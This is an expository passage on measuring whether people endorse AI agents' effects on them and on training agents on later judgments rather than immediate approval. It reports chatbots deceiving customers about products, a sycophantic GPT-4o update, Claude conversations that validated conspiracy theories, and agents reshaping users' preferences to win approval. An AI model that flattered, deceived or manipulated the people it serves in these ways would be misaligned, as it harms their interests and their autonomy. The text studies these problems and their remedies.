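To answer any of these questions, people have to imagine what they would have done otherwise. In a removal experiment, a random group stops using a product for a while, and researchers compare their answers with those of people who keep using it. In a well-known early example, published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Those who deactivated it did more offline, including seeing friends and family, and reported somewhat higher wellbeing.

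*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to AI assistants, which people use quite differently from games. The trial randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without them for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The comparison group went one day without AI, instead of none, so that both groups would have similar expectations and be about equally likely to finish.

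Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, and some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Mood and general wellbeing did not change detectably.

The result is suggestive but fragile. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. They gained precision by surveying people repeatedly, but an estimate that only just reaches significance (p = 0.03) tends to be too large. They also departed from their planned analysis by using all the surveys instead of only the first and last, although an analysis closer to the plan gave a similar estimate. Participants knew which group they were in. The trial also excluded anyone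 unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, so it provides little evidence about the people who value AI most.

Taking the product away can reveal effects that people would not report if asked directly, since few would think to connect loneliness with help on a spreadsheet. But it does not show whether they endorse using the product, because someone may think the help is worth slight loneliness. Their opinion should be better informed after two weeks without the product, so that is a good time to ask whether they want it back and under what conditions.

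Game developers could remove only the AI player from a random half of servers for two weeks. People on those servers could keep playing, so they would not need to be paid, and they would find out what their evenings are like without the AI player.

### Who answers

In the ChatGPT trial, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The researchers offered an $80 bonus for two weeks of abstinence and $5.71 for one day, which may explain the gap. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out, the one-day group would have looked less lonely than it was, and the estimated benefit of removal would be too small.

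Fewer people respond after longer delays. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and 439 of them (37%) answered a follow-up about a year later. In a game, people who have stopped playing will probably respond least often, and they are also the most likely to have been dissatisfied.

The usual remedy is to weight each answer by the inverse of the probability of getting it. If yᵢ is the rating from player i and pᵢ is the probability that a player like i answers, the weighted average is

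Σᵢ (yᵢ / pᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ (1 / pᵢ).

In this invented example, 1,000 players met each version of the AI player. Three months later, half of those still playing answer a survey, but only a tenth of those who have stopped do:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Still playing | 800 | 600 |
| Their answers | 400, averaging 6.5 | 300, averaging 7 |
| Stopped playing | 200 | 400 |
| Their answers | 20, averaging 5 | 40, averaging 3 |
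| Plain average of answers | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 5.4 |

Each respondent who still plays represents 2 people, and each who stopped playing represents 10. For policy B, the weighted average is (300 × 2 × 7 + 40 × 10 × 3) ÷ 1,000 = 5.4. B is slightly ahead on the plain average because so many of its dissatisfied players left and did not answer.

Weighting assumes that former players who don't reply resemble those who do. This may not hold, because the angriest players could be the most likely to reply. If the 360 silent former players of policy B would have given an average rating of 5 instead of 3, B's true average would be 6.1, almost the same as A's estimate. Zhang and colleagues instead used the Heckman correction, which allows for unrecorded differences between those who answer and those who don't, but it needs its own assumptions about how answering is related to opinion.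 It is safer to choose some of the silent players at random and pay them enough that nearly all answer.

### How many answers a comparison needs

If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, developers need about 1,090 answers per policy to detect a difference of 0.3 points between two finished policies, using the earlier formula for affect and regret. For a yes-or-no question, they need about 1,250 answers per policy to tell apart one policy where 70% of people would choose the evening again and another where 75% would.

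Uneven weights raise these numbers, because a few answers then have a large influence on the result. A common approximation for the effective number of answers is (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is the weight of each answer. The 340 answers about policy B are worth only

1,000² ÷ (300 × 2² + 40 × 10²) ≈ 192

equally weighted ones. At that rate, developers would have to start with about 5,700 players per policy. If payment raised the response rate of former players to 50%, all the weights would be equal and about 2,200 players would be enough. Money spent on reaching people who have left is therefore likely to be well spent.

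Asking the same players about several sessions also helps. If a fifth of the variation in ratings comes from stable differences between people, as Ahmed and colleagues found for regret about phone use, collecting five ratings from each player reduces the number of players needed from 1,090 to about 390. Even unlimited ratings would not reduce it below about 220. Letting each player try both policies in random order would cancel out the stable differences, but developers could then hardly attribute a verdict given three months later to either policy. When several people share a server, developers must assign the whole server to one policy, and they will need more players because people on the same server have similar experiences.

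### A protocol for a game with AI players

A protocol can combine these methods by having players judge the same session at three different times. The server randomly picks one session per player and, when the session starts, asks how long the player intends to stay. The AI player should not ask the questions. It should also have no information about which sessions are part of the study, because it could learn to behave better in them.

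| When | What the player sees first | What the answer tests |
|---|---|---|
| End of the session | Nothing | No condition of reflective endorsement; it is a baseline |
| One week later | A balanced summary of the session | Whether the verdict is considered, and informed of ordinary facts |
| Three months later | The same summary | Whether the verdict is stable |
| Immediately afterwards, in the same survey | An account of what the AI players did and what their developers rewarded | Whether the verdict is informed of the agents' conduct |

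The main question is always "Was this session worth your time?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. After a week, the player has slept and felt some of the consequences but still remembers details. The summary is the balanced reminder proposed earlier for questions about regret, plus the session's planned length. Before rating the session, the player says what they would otherwise have done and gives one reason for and one against spending the evening that way.

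Developers can test whether this reflection matters by having one random group skip it and another skip the summary. If all the groups give similar ratings, a quick answer is probably as good as a considered one for this kind of evening.

The disclosure at three months has to be specific. The castle player might be told that the AI player knocked down the wall at 8:55 and that its score rose with every minute the person stayed. The disclosure should also identify which teammates and opponents were AI. Asking the same question twice in a row may suggest that the answer ought to change, so a random group should receive only harmless facts, such as how many stones the AI player carried. Players will post what they learn, so all study sessions must end before the first disclosure goes out. Developers should get consent at the start and let people decline details that would spoil a game's secrets.

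Suppose policy B averages 7.8 at the end of the session, 5.9 after a week, 6.0 after three months and 3.5 after disclosure, while the group that received harmless facts stays at 6.0. The first drop suggests that players rated the session too highly before they had seen its consequences and thought about it. The last drop shows that much of the remaining approval depended on players not knowing the disclosed facts. Individual ratings may have changed between one week and three months even though the averages are similar, because half the players could have gone up by three points and the other half down by three. Developers should therefore look at each player's answers, and could count as endorsers only those who give at least 6 at one week, at three months and after disclosure.

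No step can establish that a player's verdict is free of manipulation. Disclosure reveals when approval depended on a hidden act, but some manipulation works in the open, such as sulking that makes a teammate feel guilty about logging off, and a player may read a full account of it and still approve. Developers could compare the values of people who played with the AI player with those of people who never met it. This would show whether the AI player had changed people's values, but not whether it did so through manipulation or legitimate persuasion.

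## Training on later judgments instead of immediate approval

Developers can use later judgments to compare finished versions of an AI player, or as the reward during training, so that the AI player learns to do what people will approve of afterwards. Training is the harder use because it needs many ratings soon after the actions being rated, and later judgments are few and arrive late. Nearly all the evidence on how to do it comes from chatbots and social media.

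### Ratings that depend on a prediction

Suppose the AI player on the castle server proposes a trip to a distant quarry, and the human player rates the proposal immediately. The rating can reflect only what they expect to find. In this invented example, the trip is worth 10 if the quarry has marble and nothing otherwise, the chance of marble is 30%, and staying to build is worth 5. If the AI player gives the true chance, the human rates the trip at 3 and stays to build. If it says the chance is 90%, the human rates the trip at 9, goes, and gets 3 on average.

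An agent can raise immediate ratings by improving outcomes or by raising people's expectations of them, and raising expectations is often easier. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on immediate ratings and found that the chatbots often learned to exaggerate or invent good points and leave out bad ones, which the researchers call "positive illusion".

### The GPT-4o update

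In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. It did not report how much each change contributed.

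Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It had measured these by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are all immediate feedback or engagement. The trial was therefore unlikely to catch a fault that came from pursuing immediate approval.

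OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. After seeing how the model behaved, it changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI said in its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

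### Showing people a simulated outcome

Developers could avoid the problem by collecting ratings after people have experienced the consequences, but this is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice just to collect their ratings may be unethical. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences instead. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a person talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A separate model then simulates what follows, and the person sees the result before rating the chatbot. Developers then train the chatbot on these ratings as usual.

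The method replaces one expected value with another. Let EU(s) be the utility that a person can expect if the world is in state s and they act as they would after the conversation. The two values are

foresight value = E[ EU(s) ], with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation,

hindsight value = E[ EU(s) ], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs.

The conversation affects both the foresight value and the hindsight value by influencing what the person does. Only the foresight value also depends on what the conversation leads the person to believe about the result. When the AI player exaggerates the odds of finding marble, the foresight value of the trip is 9, but the hindsight value is 3 if the simulator has the true odds.

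Even an inaccurate simulator can remove the AI player's reason to exaggerate. Suppose it puts the chance of marble at 40%. The trip then gets an average rating of 4 whatever the AI player said about it, so the AI player does better by proposing to build, which gets a 5. This works only if the simulator's errors are independent of the conversation. If the simulator adopted the AI player's claim of 90%, exaggerating would once again raise the trip's rating. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input.

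But independence is not always enough. If the simulator put the chance of marble at 60%, the trip would earn 6, and the AI player would gain by sending people to the quarry. They would stay at home if they knew the true odds, so the AI player would have a reason to lie. Simulator errors are tolerable if they leave the options in the right order, but an agent can exploit any error that ranks a worse option first.

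A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Suppose each step is a day, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, so that no future can be worth more than 10. Stopping after a week can then cause an error of up to 4.3, and stopping after a month an error of up to 0.4. An AI player whose suggestions cost people sleep for a few days would need only a short simulation, but one that affected their friendships would need a much longer one.

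### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that advise customers. In the shopping task, a customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement. The chatbot has access to the price and eight features of each product, and the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one whose purchase fails the requirement gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

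In one test, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two of the televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, while the listing for a third, at $1,010, did not specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the cheapest one was 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which had a utility of 1, compared with 0.77 for the $1,860 one.

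The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, gave the feedback and simulated the outcomes. These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task with one common training algorithm:

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
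| Hindsight, with the larger model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that did not meet their requirement, although nearly all of them were delighted with the service. The small simulator predicted outcomes less accurately than the large one but worked almost as well, which the theory suggests is possible.

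In the restaurant and course-advice tasks, training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight training substantially improved utility. The effects also extended beyond the training tasks. On a test of whether models can tell made-up answers from genuine ones, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 0.58 after hindsight training.

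Most of these experiments used partial hindsight, in which customers learn only about the product they bought, so a chatbot can still deceive them about the others. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to suspect that they had overpaid by $180. When customers learned about all the products, the gap between satisfaction and utility was smaller.

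### How people rated the chatbots

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with an assigned requirement. Participants chose questions from a menu to ask one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, decided whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

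| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Developers with only the first ratings would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good, but in this experiment one additional fact was enough to show that they were not.

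The study was an easy case for hindsight, though, because the relevant fact was simple, undisputed and available at once. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, spent no money of their own and did not have to live with a television. Their second ratings were better informed than their first, but the study did not test whether participants had thought them through or would have given the same ratings a month later.

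The training relied on simulated customers. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer every time. This is encouraging, but ten out of ten would not be very surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 75%. It is also unclear how the results carry over to today's much larger models, which may be better at simulating outcomes but also at finding the simulator's mistakes. The theory treats a person's preferences as fixed, so it does not cover an agent that gets approval by changing what people want.

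A game server has an advantage as a simulator because it can run the game itself. It could play out the trip to the quarry several times, or show what the castle would have looked like if the player had stayed to build. But running the game would not show how tired the player would be at work the next day, so developers would need a model of people's lives outside the game, or would have to wait and ask.

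### Consequences that people never notice

People can correct a rating in hindsight only if they find out what went wrong. Evidence from real use of a chatbot suggests that they often do not. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It used a language model to look for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgments, or leading them to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

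The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. This does not prove that people like being disempowered, because few users rate conversations, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

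In some conversations, users later described what had happened. In about 50 cases, they had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most people in this group said they still believed the theories and did not express regret.

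The ratings followed the same pattern. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs, and much less often to those in which they had acted against their values. The second result follows partly from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify those cases. They could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it, so the true number of regretted messages is probably higher than they found.

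Asking these users again a month later would help with the messages but do little about the conspiracy theories, since people who still held the false beliefs would presumably still approve. A simulated outcome could be more useful here than a real one, because it can include facts the person would never have discovered. The player whose AI teammate knocked down the castle wall would similarly need the kind of disclosure described in the previous section. But somebody has to know the facts to disclose them, and although a server log records who destroyed a wall, no log records whether a user's neighbours are really spying on them.

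Developers rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose the best. The share of disempowering replies among its choices changed little when it had more replies to choose from. On these conversations, the reward model did not share the ratings' bias towards disempowering replies, but it did not steer away from such replies either.

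### Predicting the later answer

An AI player may take hundreds of actions in an evening, while only a few players answer a survey three months later. Developers can survey a random sample of players, fit a second model that predicts the answers from what those players did during and soon after the session, and apply it to everyone else. The predicted answer then serves as the reward. On the castle server, the model might use whether players stopped when they had planned to, whether they visited the finished hall the next day, and how often they turned down the AI player's suggestions.

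Social media companies already train models on ratings that users give immediately. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta corrects the ratings for who gets asked and who responds, then trains an additional layer of its ranking model on them. The same method could use later judgments instead, but they would be harder to predict.

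Even immediate survey answers are hard to predict. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were using surveys about individual posts or videos. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. An evening of play offers more information than one post, but Ahmed and colleagues' model for predicting regret about phone sessions did little better than chance for people it had not been trained on.

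Weak predictions of players' later judgments can still be useful for training if the errors average out over many sessions, but the errors may stop averaging out once the agent starts to maximise the predictions. Suppose the model has learned that players who type "thanks" tend to approve of the evening later. An AI player can get more thanks by handing out small gifts, which will raise the predictions even if players' later judgments don't improve.

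Developers can guard against this by continuing to survey a random sample of players. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 7.1 for policy B, but the sampled players' ratings average 1.5 points below the model's predictions for them. The corrected average is 5.6, and the model needs retraining. When developers compare policies this way, using predictions reduces the number of survey answers they need by at most r², where r is the correlation between predicted and actual answers. That is 4% when r is 0.2 and about half when r is 0.7. The predictions are mainly useful for giving the agent a reward for every session.

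Developers can also use a prediction model to learn which kinds of behaviour indicate approval, instead of guessing. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in posts. The accounts that users followed tended to express the users' own values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted tended to go against those values (−0.15).

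Replies may be one reason. People mostly liked and reposted what matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such tendency, perhaps because people often reply to object. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The finding about replies is tentative because it apparently rests on only about 65 of them. But an AI player rewarded for conversation could similarly learn to say things that players feel they have to argue with.

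### What happened when platforms used surveys

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether its model predicted that people would call them worth their time. Cunningham and colleagues report that views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models, though not all, correlated with long-term retention, but there is no clear public evidence on this.

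Effects on people's overall opinions were much smaller. A major 2018 change to Facebook's ranking, intended to promote meaningful social interaction, raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on general wellbeing. Social media posts are a small part of people's lives, as are AI players, and changes in ranking usually shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 6,300 people in each group.

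The length of a test can also reverse its result. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Both companies measured engagement rather than approval, but their results show that a developer who runs two-week tests may reject a change that would have increased engagement in the long run.

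Workshop participants also warned that "worth your time" is a low bar because people rate almost everything highly on it, so the question proposed in the previous section may need more demanding answer options. They also warned that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use controls such as "see less like this". The low-effort "not this" button in Shirali's model would therefore help few players directly, though a model could learn from those who press it. In 2022, Facebook used rare negative reactions to predict which posts people would dislike. When it added these predictions to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%.

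### Ranking by what people say they want

Those experiments changed one part of a ranking system. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined what a feed might look like if it depended entirely on what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users and the ten most recent posts from the accounts each user followed. The users saw these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown more like each one.

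Users liked the posts the algorithm chose only slightly more than the most recent posts (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the political posts it chose less (by 0.18). The posts it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24).

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts each user had said they most wanted, out of roughly twenty. Its posts expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the algorithm's feed. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing people fewer posts from their political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, instead of at random, much of this side effect went away.

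The third feed used people's actual answers, which a real platform would have to predict. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, choosing the best half of the posts would yield only about a fifth of the improvement, although a platform could choose from thousands of posts rather than twenty. The answers were also immediate feedback, since people gave them right after reading the posts. Someone might enjoy a feed of posts they agree with and later wish they had heard from the other side.

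An AI player that followed players' stated wishes could have a similar side effect. If it grouped people by whom they said they wanted to play with, players might have a more pleasant evening, but newcomers and people with unpopular views might end up playing alone.

### What developers say they aim at

Two leading AI companies have published aims that go beyond immediate approval. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, quoted at the start, rules out engagement that does not serve the person and allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Of the published aims described here, this comes closest to reflective endorsement. It leaves the model to judge what people would endorse, which is different from asking people later and training on their answers.

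After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not specify how it would measure this or what period counted as long-term. Satisfaction is a weaker standard than endorsement, since a user can remain satisfied with a false belief for years.

OpenAI sets out its broader aims in the Model Spec, its formal framework for how models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2026 version is organised around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the basis for the rest. Within OpenAI's limits, a model should serve what people value and should normally treat their instructions as the best evidence of it. An AI player built on this principle would stop proposing tasks after ten o'clock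 if a human player had asked it to, even if that person would happily have accepted one more. But people give instructions before they know how things will turn out, so they can regret an instruction as they can any other choice.

These documents are not evidence of how the models behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic update. The conversations with Claude in which people later regretted their messages took place before Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, so they cannot show whether the constitution has made a difference. To find out, Anthropic could ask users about particular conversations a few weeks afterwards and compare the answers across versions of Claude.

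## When the agent can change the person who judges it

An AI agent rewarded for a player's later approval can earn it by helping with what the player cares about, or by changing the player so that they approve of whatever it did. The safeguards described so far mostly correct for haste and missing facts. They do little when a player's values have changed, because that player may know all the facts, think it over for a week and still sincerely approve. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one form of this "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shapes people's wishes to suit its own objectives while appearing to serve those wishes.

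### Values as part of what the agent acts on

Reinforcement learning normally treats the reward function as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the situation at step t has two parts. One is the state of the world, sₜ. The other is the person's cognitive state, θₜ, which includes everything about them that affects how they would rate an action, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. The agent's action aₜ can change both:

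(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T( · | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Here T gives the probability of each possible next situation. Every θ has its own reward function, so the same evening can get different ratings under different θ. If one policy is best under every reward function, developers can choose it. Otherwise, "maximise the reward" is an incomplete instruction until they decide which θ's ratings count.

In this invented example, the castle player loves building. The AI player can help, do nothing, or steer the player towards grinding, which means repeating a simple task for points, such as mining the same rock. One evening of grinding gives the player a grinder's values, and they last. Otherwise the player remains a builder. These are the ratings of one evening:

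| What the AI player does | By a builder's values | By a grinder's values |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to build | 5 | 2 |
| Steers the player towards grinding | 1 | 6 |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |

If the player's final values count, helping earns 5, because the player is still a builder at the end, and grinding earns 6, because the player has become a grinder by then. An agent that maximises the final rating will therefore turn the player into a grinder. If the initial values count, helping earns 5 and grinding earns 1, so the agent will help the player build.

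Developers could instead rate each evening by the values the player holds when it begins, then add up the ratings. Helping for n evenings then earns 5n. Grinding earns 1 on the first evening and 6 on each later one, for a total of 6n − 5, which is more than 5n when n is greater than 5. An agent that plans one evening ahead will help to build, but one that plans a month ahead will convert the player to grinding. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two sets of values and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

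Making the agent plan less far ahead does not always help, however. Clickbait can get a news recommender the most clicks on the next step, even though it leaves readers disillusioned and less likely to click later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid it.

### The moment that each training method favours

Carroll and colleagues also matched common training methods to the values that they implicitly count:

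| Values that count | Training that roughly does this | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time | Grinding, when planning for more than five evenings |
| Those held at the end | Ratings of a whole clip or conversation after the person has seen it | Grinding |
| Those held at the start | A reward model learned once, then used to train for long interactions | Building |
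| Those held now, ignoring all later steps | Ratings of single chatbot replies | Building |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | Some research proposals | Building |

The matches are loose. Ratings of single replies belong in the fourth row if each reply is one step, but in the second row if each word is a step, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it. Someone rating a flattering reply has already been flattered by it. An AI player whose reward came from a survey three months later would also belong in the second row. Carroll and colleagues call the second row's objective "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores what the person thought beforehand. Hindsight simulation does not solve this problem because it treats the person's values as fixed.

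Counting the initial values has problems too, including lock-in, where the agent keeps people as they were when it learned their preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a thought experiment in *Overcooked*, a game in which players make soup together. The human player initially enjoys only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. Each soup takes three onions and one delivery, so a person who enjoys carrying onions gets three enjoyable tasks per soup instead of one. A robot teammate that counts the person's values at each moment, or at the end, has a reason to block the plates until the person gives in and carries onions. A robot that counts the initial values has a reason to block the onions, in case the person learns to like carrying them.

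An agent that judges outcomes by a person's initial values may also change those values. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The agent pushes him into poetry and keeps him there because his earlier self rates that life highly.

No formula that uses only the ratings can be right in every case. Carroll and colleagues give two examples with identical numbers. In one, a system turns someone into a conspiracy theorist who is then glad of the change. In the other, a digital trainer nudges a tired person off the couch, and once energetic, the person wants to be nudged. Most people would probably object more to the conspiracy theories than to the exercise. On the castle server, a player who found Gothic vaulting tedious at first and later loved it could give it the same ratings as grinding. To tell a welcome change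 from an unwelcome one, developers need to know what the person is becoming and how the agent brought it about.

### Requiring every set of values to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is allowed only if every set of values rates it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

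where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the values θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, the agent must choose one that could not be better by some values without being worse by others.

This works well when the present situation is bad by all the values. In one example, a person cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher both consider indecision the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career.

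On the castle server, the rule allows the AI player only to do nothing. A builder rates grinding below an idle evening (1 against 3), and a grinder rates help with building below it (2 against 3). The grinder's objection is strange, because there will be no grinder unless the AI player creates one, but the rule counts every set of values that some policy could produce. Each new way of changing people therefore adds a possible veto, so a more capable AI player may be allowed to do less.

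### Endorsement as a limit

Kanwal and Tran accept that agents will influence people's preferences and try to set bounds on how. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, the agent maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing within several limits. One of them is the endorsement condition described at the start. With τ for the whole course of events up to time T, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end, it is

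J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl,

where D_refl is the dissatisfaction and ε_refl is the tolerance.

The framework does not specify how to compute dissatisfaction. A simple choice is to rate what happened and the best available alternative by the player's final values, then take the amount by which the alternative rates higher, or zero if it doesn't. After an evening of building, the player rates the evening at 5 and the best alternative, an idle evening, at 3. After an evening of grinding, the player has become a grinder and rates the evening at 6 and the best alternative at 3. Dissatisfaction is zero in both cases, so both policies pass, however low the tolerance.

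The endorsement limit alone therefore does not stop manipulation. If the agent's main objective were minutes online and grinders stayed longer, it would still turn the player into one. The limit could even give the agent a new reason to influence people. Suppose the AI player prolongs evenings until the player's dissatisfaction exceeds the tolerance. It can comply by letting the player leave earlier, but it can also comply without losing any minutes by persuading the player that late nights are time well spent.

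Kanwal and Tran add four companion requirements:

- *Inner coherence* limits the conflict that builds up between a person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far the agent may move a person's preferences from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the agent to increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape preferences.
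- *Empowerment* requires the agent to keep more of a person's options open the less certain it is about what they want.

Epistemic integrity would rule out knocking down the castle wall and letting the player believe that it collapsed by itself. But a player can become a contented grinder without any false belief or inner conflict, so preventing the conversion depends mainly on bounded influence. That limit compares the agent's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

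Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] ), with Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

Here d is a distance between the average preferences under the two policies, B is the total budget for influence, and δ_max is the cap on influence at any one time.

Suppose we measure the player's values by the weight they give to grinding, from 0 to 1. This weight would stay at 0 without the AI player, but rises by 0.1 a week with it. After four weeks, the weekly gaps between the two add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1. A budget of 1 would stop the AI player when the weight is only 0.4, long before the player has become a committed grinder.

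But the formula counts the gap again every week, so a harmless new taste with a weight of 0.1 would also use up the budget after ten weeks. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, however slowly the person moved. The averages can also hide influence. If the AI player were equally likely to push someone's taste for raids up or down by the same amount, the average would not change.

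Choosing the baseline is difficult too. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Under that baseline, helping a compulsive grinder cut down would use up an AI player's budget.

They also leave open how to represent preferences, how to find out whether someone is dissatisfied, which alternatives count as available, and how strict each limit should be. These choices determine what the framework allows. For example, it allows the conversion if the budget is large enough, but if the budget is zero, the AI player is not allowed to interest anyone in Gothic vaulting.

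### Systems that learned to influence their users

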